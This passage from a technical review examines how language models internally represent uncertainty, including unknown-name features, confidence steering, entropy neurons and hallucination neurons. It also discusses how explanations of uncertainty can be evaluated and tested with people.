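A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75, the difference between the two rates. Ranking features by their lowest score across the four types of name favors those that work on every type. The best ones were in the middle layers. One responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A matching feature for known names responded to LeBron James.

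On questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2B model decline to answer almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

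The researchers strengthened a feature by adding a vector about twice as long as the layer's usual activity, so this test shows what the feature can do under extreme conditions. The removal test is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature when it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the question attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve learned facts.

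*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes similar features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks this model a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default. Features for known names and answers suppress them, although recognising a name isn't the same as knowing the answer. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport.

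The same mechanism helps explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Weakening these active features enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name and responded as if it could also recall a paper he wrote. Checking only whether the model recognised the name would have given no warning of the error.

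These features are only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan, and the changes that did work were much larger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases.

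### Steering a model's confidence

A more general signal would also apply to questions that don't contain a name. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Gemma 3 27B using multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They compared 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which its preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They took the difference between the model's average activity on the two groups as a "confidence" direction.

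They then added or subtracted this direction while the model answered 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence and on 66.5% when they lowered it. This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that it tracks what the model knows. As the share of questions the model answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, the accuracy of its answers rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. Accuracy should have risen more if the model was mainly skipping questions it would get wrong.

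Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from moving confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they define confidence in an option as the model's probability of choosing it, and the model chooses the most probable option. A shift in those probabilities is almost the same thing as a change in the decision, so it explains little about what caused that decision.

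Another of their results suggests that a single "confidence" feature would be too simple an account. They asked four models to rate their own answers in a separate step. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, but they helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

### Separating uncertainty from errors

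A model can be unsure of a right answer or confident in a wrong one. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, therefore looked separately for SAE features associated with uncertainty and with error. They use "disentangle" to mean this separation, not the separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for four answer options, which combines both kinds.

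They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. They used half of its 14,042 questions to find features and the other half to check the results. Questions in the lowest quarter of entropies counted as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, which gave four groups:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

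The answers in groups A and C were all correct, but the model was uncertain in C, so a feature significantly more active in C than in A was linked to uncertainty. The model was confident in both A and B but wrong in B, so a feature more active in B than in A was linked to errors. Features that passed only one of these tests were called "pure", and those that passed both were called "confounded". Neither test used group D, the uncertain errors.

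| Type of feature | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 |

The researchers then suppressed up to five features of each type in every layer, one at a time. Suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, 68% of the 137 tested had a near-zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 points. Some uncertainty features had much larger effects. Suppressing one in layer 31, near the end of Llama, lowered accuracy by 10.21 points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.70 points.

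For the mixed features, they kept those whose suppression reduced entropy without lowering accuracy on the first half of the questions. They then suppressed all of these together on the other half. As a control, they did the same with random active features that had passed the same filter:

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
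| Llama | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential to the model, incorrectness features are inert and mixed features are harmful.

### More accurate or only more confident?

In Llama, entropy fell by 75%, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 38.09% to 36.99%, so the model may have become more overconfident.

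A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. For a given entropy H, confidence is highest when the other three options share the remaining probability equally, and it cannot be lower than e^(−H). The same limits apply to average confidence for a given average entropy. If the entropies are in nats, the usual unit, Llama's average confidence was at most 76% before the suppression and at least 81% after it. Average confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by at most 14 points before the suppression and by at least 18 points after it.

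Another of their experiments shows that a fall in entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. They selected 86 mixed features solely for reducing entropy. Suppressing these lowered entropy by 0.60, about as much as before, but it also lowered accuracy by 10.78 points and made the model more certain of wrong answers.

The gain in Llama's accuracy is small but probably real. Llama answered about 77 more questions correctly out of roughly 7,000, and the random features produced almost no gain. The same 55 features also raised accuracy by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 0.70 on RACE, a reading test. Gemma's gain on MMLU is only about 14 answers, which could easily be due to chance.

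Many of the uncertainty features aren't essential to accuracy. Of the 160 the researchers tested in Llama, 63 passed the filter, meaning that suppressing any one of them didn't lower accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together reduced entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy. The few features whose suppression greatly lowers accuracy may also do more than represent uncertainty. For example, a late feature could help the model choose between answer letters, so suppressing it would lower accuracy whatever else it represented. The random control can't settle this, because its filter removed every feature whose suppression lowered accuracy.

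Many of the incorrectness features may be chance results, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. A feature unrelated to errors has about a 2.5% chance of passing a two-sided test in the required direction. Among 10,000 such features, about 250 would pass, and Llama had 255 pure incorrectness features. This would help explain why suppressing them did nothing and why they predicted errors little better than chance.

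The types also depend on where the researchers draw the line between confident and uncertain. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, 90.2% of Llama's mixed features stayed mixed, but only 38.7% of the pure uncertainty features and 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features kept their type. Most of the incorrectness features became mixed, which is some evidence that they aren't all chance results, although the two splits share many questions. It also shows that "pure" is a weak label, because a feature counts as pure if it fails one of the tests, and it might pass that test with more questions.

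The mixed features do contain information about errors. The activity of three of them in layer 18 of Llama predicted whether an answer was correct with a score of 0.787 (0.5 is chance). The output's entropy did slightly better, at 0.805. When Llama answered only the questions on which the three features predicted at least a 60% chance of success, it answered 53% of all questions and got 81.3% of those right.

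Patel and colleagues compare this with giving the model an "I don't know" option, which it used on only 9% of questions, reaching 63.7% accuracy. At a similar rate of answering, using the three features to decide when to abstain gave 66.0%. It would be more useful to compare the features with abstaining whenever entropy is high, which would probably work at least as well. The result also complicates the claim that mixed features are harmful, because if they help predict errors, suppressing them may remove a useful warning.

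### Competition between features

Uncertainty might also show in how features interact. If a model is uncertain between two answers, a feature that supports one may be strong when a feature that supports the other is weak. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) looked for such pairs in Gemma-2-2B. The study sampled 20 answers per factual question and compared 200 questions whose answers varied widely with 200 whose answers varied less.

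For each group of questions, Harshavardhan took up to 300 features in each layer and correlated the activity of every pair. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger competition. The two groups' scores differed significantly in only two of the 13 layers tested, layers 0 and 12.

The reported significance is probably too high, because the test treats the feature pairs as independent evidence. The 300 features form 44,850 pairs, but each feature appears in 299 of them and all the correlations come from the same 200 questions. The explanation of the layer 0 result is also doubtful. Harshavardhan suggests that uncertainty is already present before the model has used attention, but the study reads activity at the last token, which without attention carries no information about the words before it.

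Harshavardhan next tested whether competing features influence the answer by pushing the model's activity towards one feature and away from the other in each of 20 rival pairs. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of answers on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. The test used layer 10, which had the largest difference in rivalry scores between the groups, although the difference wasn't significant.

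A model can also change its answer without becoming more or less uncertain. A random direction is a weak control, too. SAE features follow patterns that the model uses, so pushing along the difference between any two of them might change more answers than a random push. Pairs of features that don't compete would have been a better control.

A score for individual questions predicted correct answers at 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token. The score compares the directions of the 50 most active features. It doesn't measure the correlations from the first experiment, which need many questions. A low score means that some of these feature directions oppose each other, which may or may not reflect competition between possible answers. According to Harshavardhan, the score's advantage is that it could show which concepts compete, but that would require reliable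 names for the features.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons change how confident a model is without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. They are in the last layer and have large output weights, but they add almost nothing directly to any token's score because they write to directions that the model's final weights map almost to zero.

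Their effect comes from a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the model's activity just before it computes the token scores. Suppose the part of the activity that determines the scores has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation divides by roughly this length, so every token's score shrinks to 3/5 of its former value. If there are two candidate tokens whose scores differed by 3, they now differ by 1.8:

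| | Likelier token | Other token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 95% | 5% | 0.28 |
| With the neuron | 86% | 14% | 0.59 |

The same token remains the most likely, but the model gives it a lower probability. To test whether entropy neurons work through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, with and without letting the normalisation adjust. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, much of the effect disappeared when the normalisation couldn't adjust. Holding the normalisation fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

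Liu and Deng applied a model's final weights directly to SAE features. Doing the same with an entropy neuron's output would miss this effect, because the neuron would score near zero for every token even though it can change entropy a lot. An explanation of uncertainty therefore has to include the normalisation step.

One of these neurons appears to act as a hedge. When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 Small predicts the next word very confidently by copying it from earlier in the text, and neuron 2378 in its last layer becomes more active. Holding the neuron's activation at its level before the repetition reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong.

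Stolfo and colleagues also traced some of the neuron's activity to three attention heads that detect repetition. When they disabled these heads, the neuron's activity returned close to its level before the text repeated. The neuron acts more as a control on confidence than as a source of doubt, so an explanation that named only the neuron would show how the model lowered its confidence but omit the reason, which is the repeated text.

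Some neurons, called token frequency neurons, move a model's prediction towards or away from how often each token occurs in general. When a model is very uncertain about the next token, its prediction tends to be close to these frequencies. Pythia 410M would otherwise predict common tokens even more often than they occur, so one such neuron makes the model less confident by making those tokens less likely.

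### Nameable features or a signal spread across many?

The features with the clearest labels have narrow jobs, such as recognising a name or scaling down the token scores. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that no single SAE feature was very informative about the broader question of whether an answer is right. They tested 24,576 features in GPT-2 Small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best feature explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes, which can combine all of a layer's activity, explained more than 35%. Only 307 features correlated significantly with correctness after correcting for the number of tests.

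The comparison favours the probe, because it can combine many signals while each feature is tested alone. A probe limited to five or ten SAE features would show more directly how widely the information is spread. The SAE also came from layer 6, but correct answers were easiest to detect at this model's last layer. Three features did fairly well in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, although that experiment used a much larger model and different questions.

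A signal can be spread across many features and still lie along one direction. Suppose a signal is the sum of 20 independent features of equal strength. Each feature explains only 5% of the signal's variance, but a probe that reads their sum explains all of it. Cho and colleagues similarly found that two to eight dimensions were enough in 11 models to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as possible. Moving Qwen2-7B's activity along their probe's direction lowered its error rate from 61% to 52%, while random directions had almost no effect.

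They don't name these dimensions, because their method finds a small space but not a unique set of axes in it.

The direction also changes with the questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Training on several sets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. If one feature represented "this answer is wrong" for all questions, a probe that found it in one set should have worked on the others too.

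Correctness isn't the same as uncertainty, and the two differ clearly on TruthfulQA. Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer was true scored 0.48 at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is about chance, because the model assigns high probability to many misconceptions. Probes on its internal activity scored 0.93. On three more typical question sets, the two methods did about equally well. The TruthfulQA result supports the idea that a model's activity contains information about errors that its stated confidence leaves out. However, the researchers supplied the answers, so the result may not hold for answers that the model writes itself.

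In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict when it would make things up. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, using questions that the model had answered correctly in either all ten attempts or none. A few neurons again predicted the errors, with nine scoring 0.81 on trivia and eight scoring 0.97 on biomedical questions, but four neurons scored only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

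The evidence that these neurons cause errors is weaker. Suppressing the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, although one would expect a model to become more accurate after losing its "hallucination neurons". Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen neurons. The search may have also selected neurons that signal correct answers, because it kept every neuron that helped the prediction in either direction.

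Many other neurons could have taken the place of those selected. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues checked across the three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a method that tries to use as few neurons as possible will keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. A method that shares the weight between similar neurons ranked different ones highest, and these included at most a quarter of the original selection. The selections also varied with the type of question. Those for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, but those for biomedical and search-engine questions shared none, so a neuron that signals errors on one kind of question may not do so on another.

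## How can an explanation of uncertainty be checked?

Suppose an explanation attributes a dog-breed classifier's uncertainty to a feature labelled "wolf's head". It can be wrong in three ways. The uncertainty estimate may predict the classifier's errors poorly. The explanation may identify the wrong cause of the estimate. Or the feature may respond to grey fur rather than to a wolf's head.

A check for one of these problems can miss the others. For example, if all members of an ensemble mislabel the wolf with equal confidence, the ensemble's variance is zero. A perfectly faithful explanation, one that matches how the model arrived at its estimate, then gives every feature a score of zero, even though the label is wrong.

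### Exact explanations of imperfect estimates

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents an uncertainty estimate with a built-in explanation. A decoder reconstructs a patient's data from the network's internal representation. Each input feature's score is the size of the decoder's error on that feature multiplied by the feature's share of importance for the prediction. The uncertainty is defined as the sum of these scores.

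In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the yes/no feature "smoker". An oncologist concluded that a yes/no answer was too crude and that one needs to know how much the patient smokes. This is sensible medical advice, but the 0.48 only means that the decoder rebuilt "smoker" badly and that the prediction relied on it. It doesn't show that recording the number of cigarettes would lower the uncertainty.

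Judging the uncertainty estimate itself requires comparing it with the model's errors. On four medical data sets, the estimate separated wrong predictions from right ones with scores between 0.79 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Its correlation with the prediction loss ranged from 0.44 to 0.69. On colorectal cancer, ordinary entropy correlated more strongly with the loss (0.70 against 0.60).

An estimate can track errors well and still lead to a wrong conclusion about where the uncertainty comes from. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) includes an artificial example in which the true noise is known:

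y = x sin x + xz + ε

Both z and ε are random, each with a variance of 0.09. For a model that is given only x, the noise variance is 0.09x² + 0.09, which is 9.09 at x = 10. If the model is also given z, the noise variance is 0.09 for every x. A correct explanation of the first model's noise would attribute it to x, but x has no effect on the noise once z is available. More training examples wouldn't reveal this, because they only make the estimate of 9.09 more accurate.

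Researchers usually can't observe the true noise in real data, so *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) checked its noise estimates on artificial data. The estimates from CatBoost, a decision-tree method, were highly correlated with the true values. This supports the method but doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on real data.

### Five properties and eight scores

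*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for uncertainty attributions. It adapts four properties from research on explaining predictions and adds a fifth, conveyance, which is whether uncertainty added on purpose shows up in the attributions.

| Property | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does uncertainty fall as one removes the highest-scoring features? | Feature flipping |
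| Consistency | Does repeating the explanation give the same result? | Repeatability, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Relative input stability |
| Compactness | Do a few features get most of the score? | Complexity, the entropy of the scores |
| Conveyance | Does a disturbed feature rise in the ranking? | Relative rank improvement |
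| Conveyance | Do the attributions match a mathematical approximation of how the model's randomness spreads? | Conveyance similarity, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation |

They tested the scores on a wine-rating dataset with 11 input features and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout or DropConnect and attributed it using Bley and colleagues' diagonal summary.

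That calculation requires an explanation method without randomness of its own. Schiller and colleagues deliberately included two methods that break this rule on the wine data. One was sampled Shapley values (SHAP), and the other was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input. A good set of scores should expose both. With dropout, the results on wine were:

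| Score | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × Input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Input stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
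| Rank improvement | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

LRP and the two gradient-based methods did much better than SHAP on most metrics. SHAP ranked the features in an almost unrelated order each time, probably because its own sampling noise added to every feature's variance. Its cosine repeatability was still 0.964. SHAP's complexity was close to the maximum for 11 features (ln 11, or 2.398), which means it spread its scores almost evenly. This helps explain the high cosine repeatability, because nearly even lists of scores have a high cosine similarity whatever order they put the features in.

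SHAP's ranking was close to random from one run to the next, but feature flipping barely detected the problem, with SHAP's result only about 9% worse than LRP's. SHAP also had the best input stability, but this is weak evidence of a good explanation because one that never changed would score perfectly.

Rank improvement is the change in a feature's rank divided by its original rank, so a rise from fourth to first scores 0.75 and a fall from first to fourth scores −3. On the wine dataset, the researchers set each feature in turn to four standard deviations above its mean. The average rank improvement would be about 0.73 if the disturbed feature always ranked first, and about −2.02 if it always ranked last. Judging by their averages, LRP and the gradient-based methods ranked it first almost every time, while LIME ranked it last.

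However, this score doesn't check whether the network became more uncertain. If a network is overconfident about extreme values, a faithful explanation will get a poor conveyance score because the uncertainty estimate is wrong. The score also gives Gradient × Input an advantage, because that method multiplies by the feature's value and so tends to favour a feature that has just been made extreme.

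On MNIST, where the researchers inverted the colours of small patches, all the averages were negative, between −0.144 and −0.440. They interpret this as an unexpected fall in the disturbed pixels' scores, but they also doubt the metric. The metric's uneven scale supports their doubt. If three pixels rise from fourth to first and one falls from first to fourth, the average is −0.19 even though most of them rose.

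### Dropout, DropConnect and disagreement between scores

DropConnect scored better than dropout on several measures. Its feature-flipping scores were 0.891 to 0.947 on wine, compared with 1.115 to 1.219 for dropout. On MNIST they were 0.490 to 0.512, compared with 0.745 to 0.749. But on wine, its input stability was worse for LRP and both gradient-based methods.

The comparison is also uneven, because Schiller and colleagues applied dropout to every linear layer but DropConnect only to the last one, to save computation. They acknowledge that this may explain the differences. It probably explains much of DropConnect's gain in conveyance similarity, which rose to between 0.976 and 0.994 on wine for LRP and the gradient-based methods. A network's numerical output is a linear function of its last layer's weights, so an approximation that assumes linearity should be nearly exact when only those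 weights are dropped. DropConnect's advantage may therefore disappear if both methods drop parts of the same layers.

For each score, the researchers also checked whether different explanation methods did well on the same examples. The correlation was below 0.5 in 12 of 16 combinations of score and data set. For feature flipping, it was 0.821 on wine but only 0.036 on MNIST. They take this low agreement as a reason not to rely on any single score.

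As they also say, low agreement of this kind doesn't show that a score is faulty, because two methods may have trouble with different examples. Contradictions between scores are more direct evidence of a fault. SHAP was best on input stability and worst on rank repeatability, and the two kinds of conveyance score were almost uncorrelated. Some scores ranked the methods in a stable order across examples, so they are still useful for comparing methods on a given data set. The tests used only two simple data sets, so it is too early to say which scores will be reliable on others.

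### Planting the answer

The clearest tests use data in which the experimenters chose the source of the uncertainty. Iversen and colleagues added five noise inputs to three real data sets and added noise to the targets in amounts that depended on those inputs. For each example, they counted how many of the five were among the explanation's five highest-scoring inputs. With a simple noise formula, approximate Shapley values for the predicted variance found 85–93% of them. InfoSHAP, the entropy-based Shapley method, found 41–79%, and CLUE, which changes an example until the model is certain, found 38–54%. On the wine data, random scores would have found about 31%, so CLUE's 38% there was little better than chance.

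A method's score can depend on which examples are used to test it. On fully artificial data, the researchers averaged each method's scores over groups of 200 examples. CLUE's top five inputs contained 85% of the planted inputs for the most uncertain examples, but only 5% for random examples and 2% for the least uncertain. This makes sense because CLUE looks for changes that reduce uncertainty, and a confident prediction has little uncertainty to reduce. The top five inputs by Shapley value contained all five planted inputs in every group.

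The type of data also matters, since the method that did best on tables was not the best on images. On the two-digit images, LRP put nearly all its score on the digit that controlled the noise, while an approximate Shapley method put only 54% there.

A method could fail a planted-noise test because the uncertainty estimate is wrong or because the explanation of that estimate is wrong. Iversen and colleagues therefore first checked that the predicted variance tracked the model's errors. They also point out that planted noise may be simpler than real noise. A good result shows that a method can find sources of uncertainty like the planted one, but not that it has found the real source in an ordinary data set.

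### Removing features

Feature flipping needs no planted answer, because it only measures how the uncertainty changes as one removes features. Its main weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so removing one source of uncertainty can create another. Several of the wine scores above are greater than 1, which suggests that removing features often raised the uncertainty. Replacing features with plausible values, as Bley and colleagues did, reduces this problem but requires a good model of how the features vary together.

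Another check is to disturb the most important features and see whether the uncertainty estimate becomes less useful. Iversen and colleagues added noise to the three highest-scoring inputs and measured the correlation between the predicted variance and the squared errors. On Ailerons, a data set with 40 inputs, the correlation fell by 0.171 when the inputs were ranked by Shapley values and by 0.025 when they were ranked by CLUE. This check connects the explanation to the quality of the estimate, but the disturbed inputs can still be unrealistic.

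Retraining the model after each removal of features avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues did this on colorectal cancer data and found that the retrained model was more accurate when they removed the features their method labeled uncertain than when they removed those chosen by a simpler version of the method. However, removing features the model never needed would also leave accuracy high. Retraining also produces a different model, which may be uncertain for different reasons.

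Even with perfectly realistic replacements, two removal tests can disagree. Suppose a model's uncertainty, in bits, is

0.8 × (the larger of A and B) + 0.2 × C

and all three features have a value of 1, so the total is 1 bit. One explanation names A as the source, and another names C. Removing A changes nothing, because B has the same effect, while removing C lowers the uncertainty to 0.8. That test favours C. But keeping only A leaves 0.8 bits, and keeping only C leaves 0.2, so a test of which feature is sufficient favours A.

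Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common criteria for explanations of predictions. Two of the criteria correspond to removing the named features and to keeping only those features, and the third measures how well the scores predict the effect of disturbing the input. They argue that the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation claims. An engineer would remove A to learn whether fixing it would help, but keep only A to learn whether it could cause doubt by itself.

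### Testing inside the model and in practice

Suppressing an internal feature tests whether it affects the uncertainty estimate, without altering the input. But suppression can put a layer into a state that never occurs in normal use, and it can miss a feature's effect if another feature duplicates it. Patel and colleagues' experiment with language models also showed that uncertainty can fall without errors becoming less frequent.

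Nor does suppression show that a feature has the right name. Suppose that suppressing "wolf's head" lowers a classifier's entropy from 0.9 bits to 0.3. An engineer could test the name by editing the picture so that the head and the fur change separately. These results are invented:

| Head | Fur | Feature's strength | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Grey | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | White | 0.1 | 0.3 |
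| Dog | Grey | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dog | White | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The feature responds to the fur rather than the head. The suppression result was correct, but an engineer who trusted the feature's name would collect pictures of wolves when the network also needed more pictures of grey dogs. A high disentanglement score wouldn't rule out this mistake, because some of these scores can be high even for mixed codes.

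Practical tests measure whether acting on an explanation helps. In the eyeglasses experiment by Bley and colleagues, adding the missing pictures would have helped even if no one had explained the uncertainty. Showing that the explanation itself helped would require comparing how much the model improves with pictures chosen using the explanation and with an equal number chosen by the uncertainty score alone. Tests in which a model can decline to answer need the same comparison, because an ordinary uncertainty score may already identify most of the predictions worth rejecting.

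### A minimal protocol

The following protocol is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. It applies to claims of the form "factor F drives this model's uncertainty":

1. State the measure, such as entropy or variance, and whether the claim is about epistemic, aleatoric or total uncertainty. Say whether it covers one prediction or a whole data set.
2. Check the estimate on new data of the kind the claim covers. Total uncertainty should be higher where the model makes more errors. A claim about only one kind of uncertainty also needs a test that changes that kind alone.
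3. Check the name. Change F while holding other likely factors fixed, and confirm that the feature follows F and not the others.
4. Change F, or suppress its feature, and measure the uncertainty again. Do the same with control features of similar strength. If suppressing F removes 0.6 bits and the controls remove 0.5, F has little special importance.
5. Repeat the test with retrained models and at least one other way of replacing or suppressing the feature.

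A claim that a particular remedy will work needs one more experiment, in which researchers apply the remedy and compare it with an equally costly alternative. Existing studies complete different parts of the protocol:

| Study | Estimate checked against errors | Name checked | Factor changed, with a control | Result repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bley and colleagues, eyeglasses | Not reported | Yes | Partly | Partly |
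| Iversen and colleagues, planted noise | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Roberts and colleagues, image and text concepts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Patel and colleagues, language-model features | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

The planted-noise study comes closest, but its task was easier because the identities of the noise inputs were already known. Bley and colleagues could check the name "eyeglasses" against outlines people had drawn on the photographs, but they changed the training data instead of removing the glasses from a picture. Patel and colleagues compared the features they suppressed with random ones, but the suppressed features are defined only by when they become active, and nobody has linked them to a factor such as a rare name or an ambiguous question.

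### Do the explanations help people decide?

People seem to like explanations of uncertainty. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, 71% of crowd workers wanted them as well as explanations of the label. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) cites an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people found such explanations more helpful than just a verdict and a numerical uncertainty. Neither result shows that people made better decisions.

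Experiments that measured people's confidence and behaviour are less encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 with explanations of uncertainty, 5.70 with explanations of the verdict and 5.78 with no explanation. Their reported reliance on the system didn't differ significantly either. They were more confident when the system was more certain, so they did respond to the uncertainty itself.

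More detail can even make people too trusting. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty, though not explanations of its source. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it relation by relation led them to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

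Wang and colleagues tested their explanations with five medical experts, who judged a model's classifications of blood cells. When the experts saw only the prediction and its uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. Adding the explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty.

The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but fairly certain, which is when a warning would be most useful. In four of those 15 answers, the explanation made an expert more confident in the wrong prediction. The experts said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. An explanation that points to the right difficulty can therefore gain someone's trust and lead them to trust a wrong answer too.
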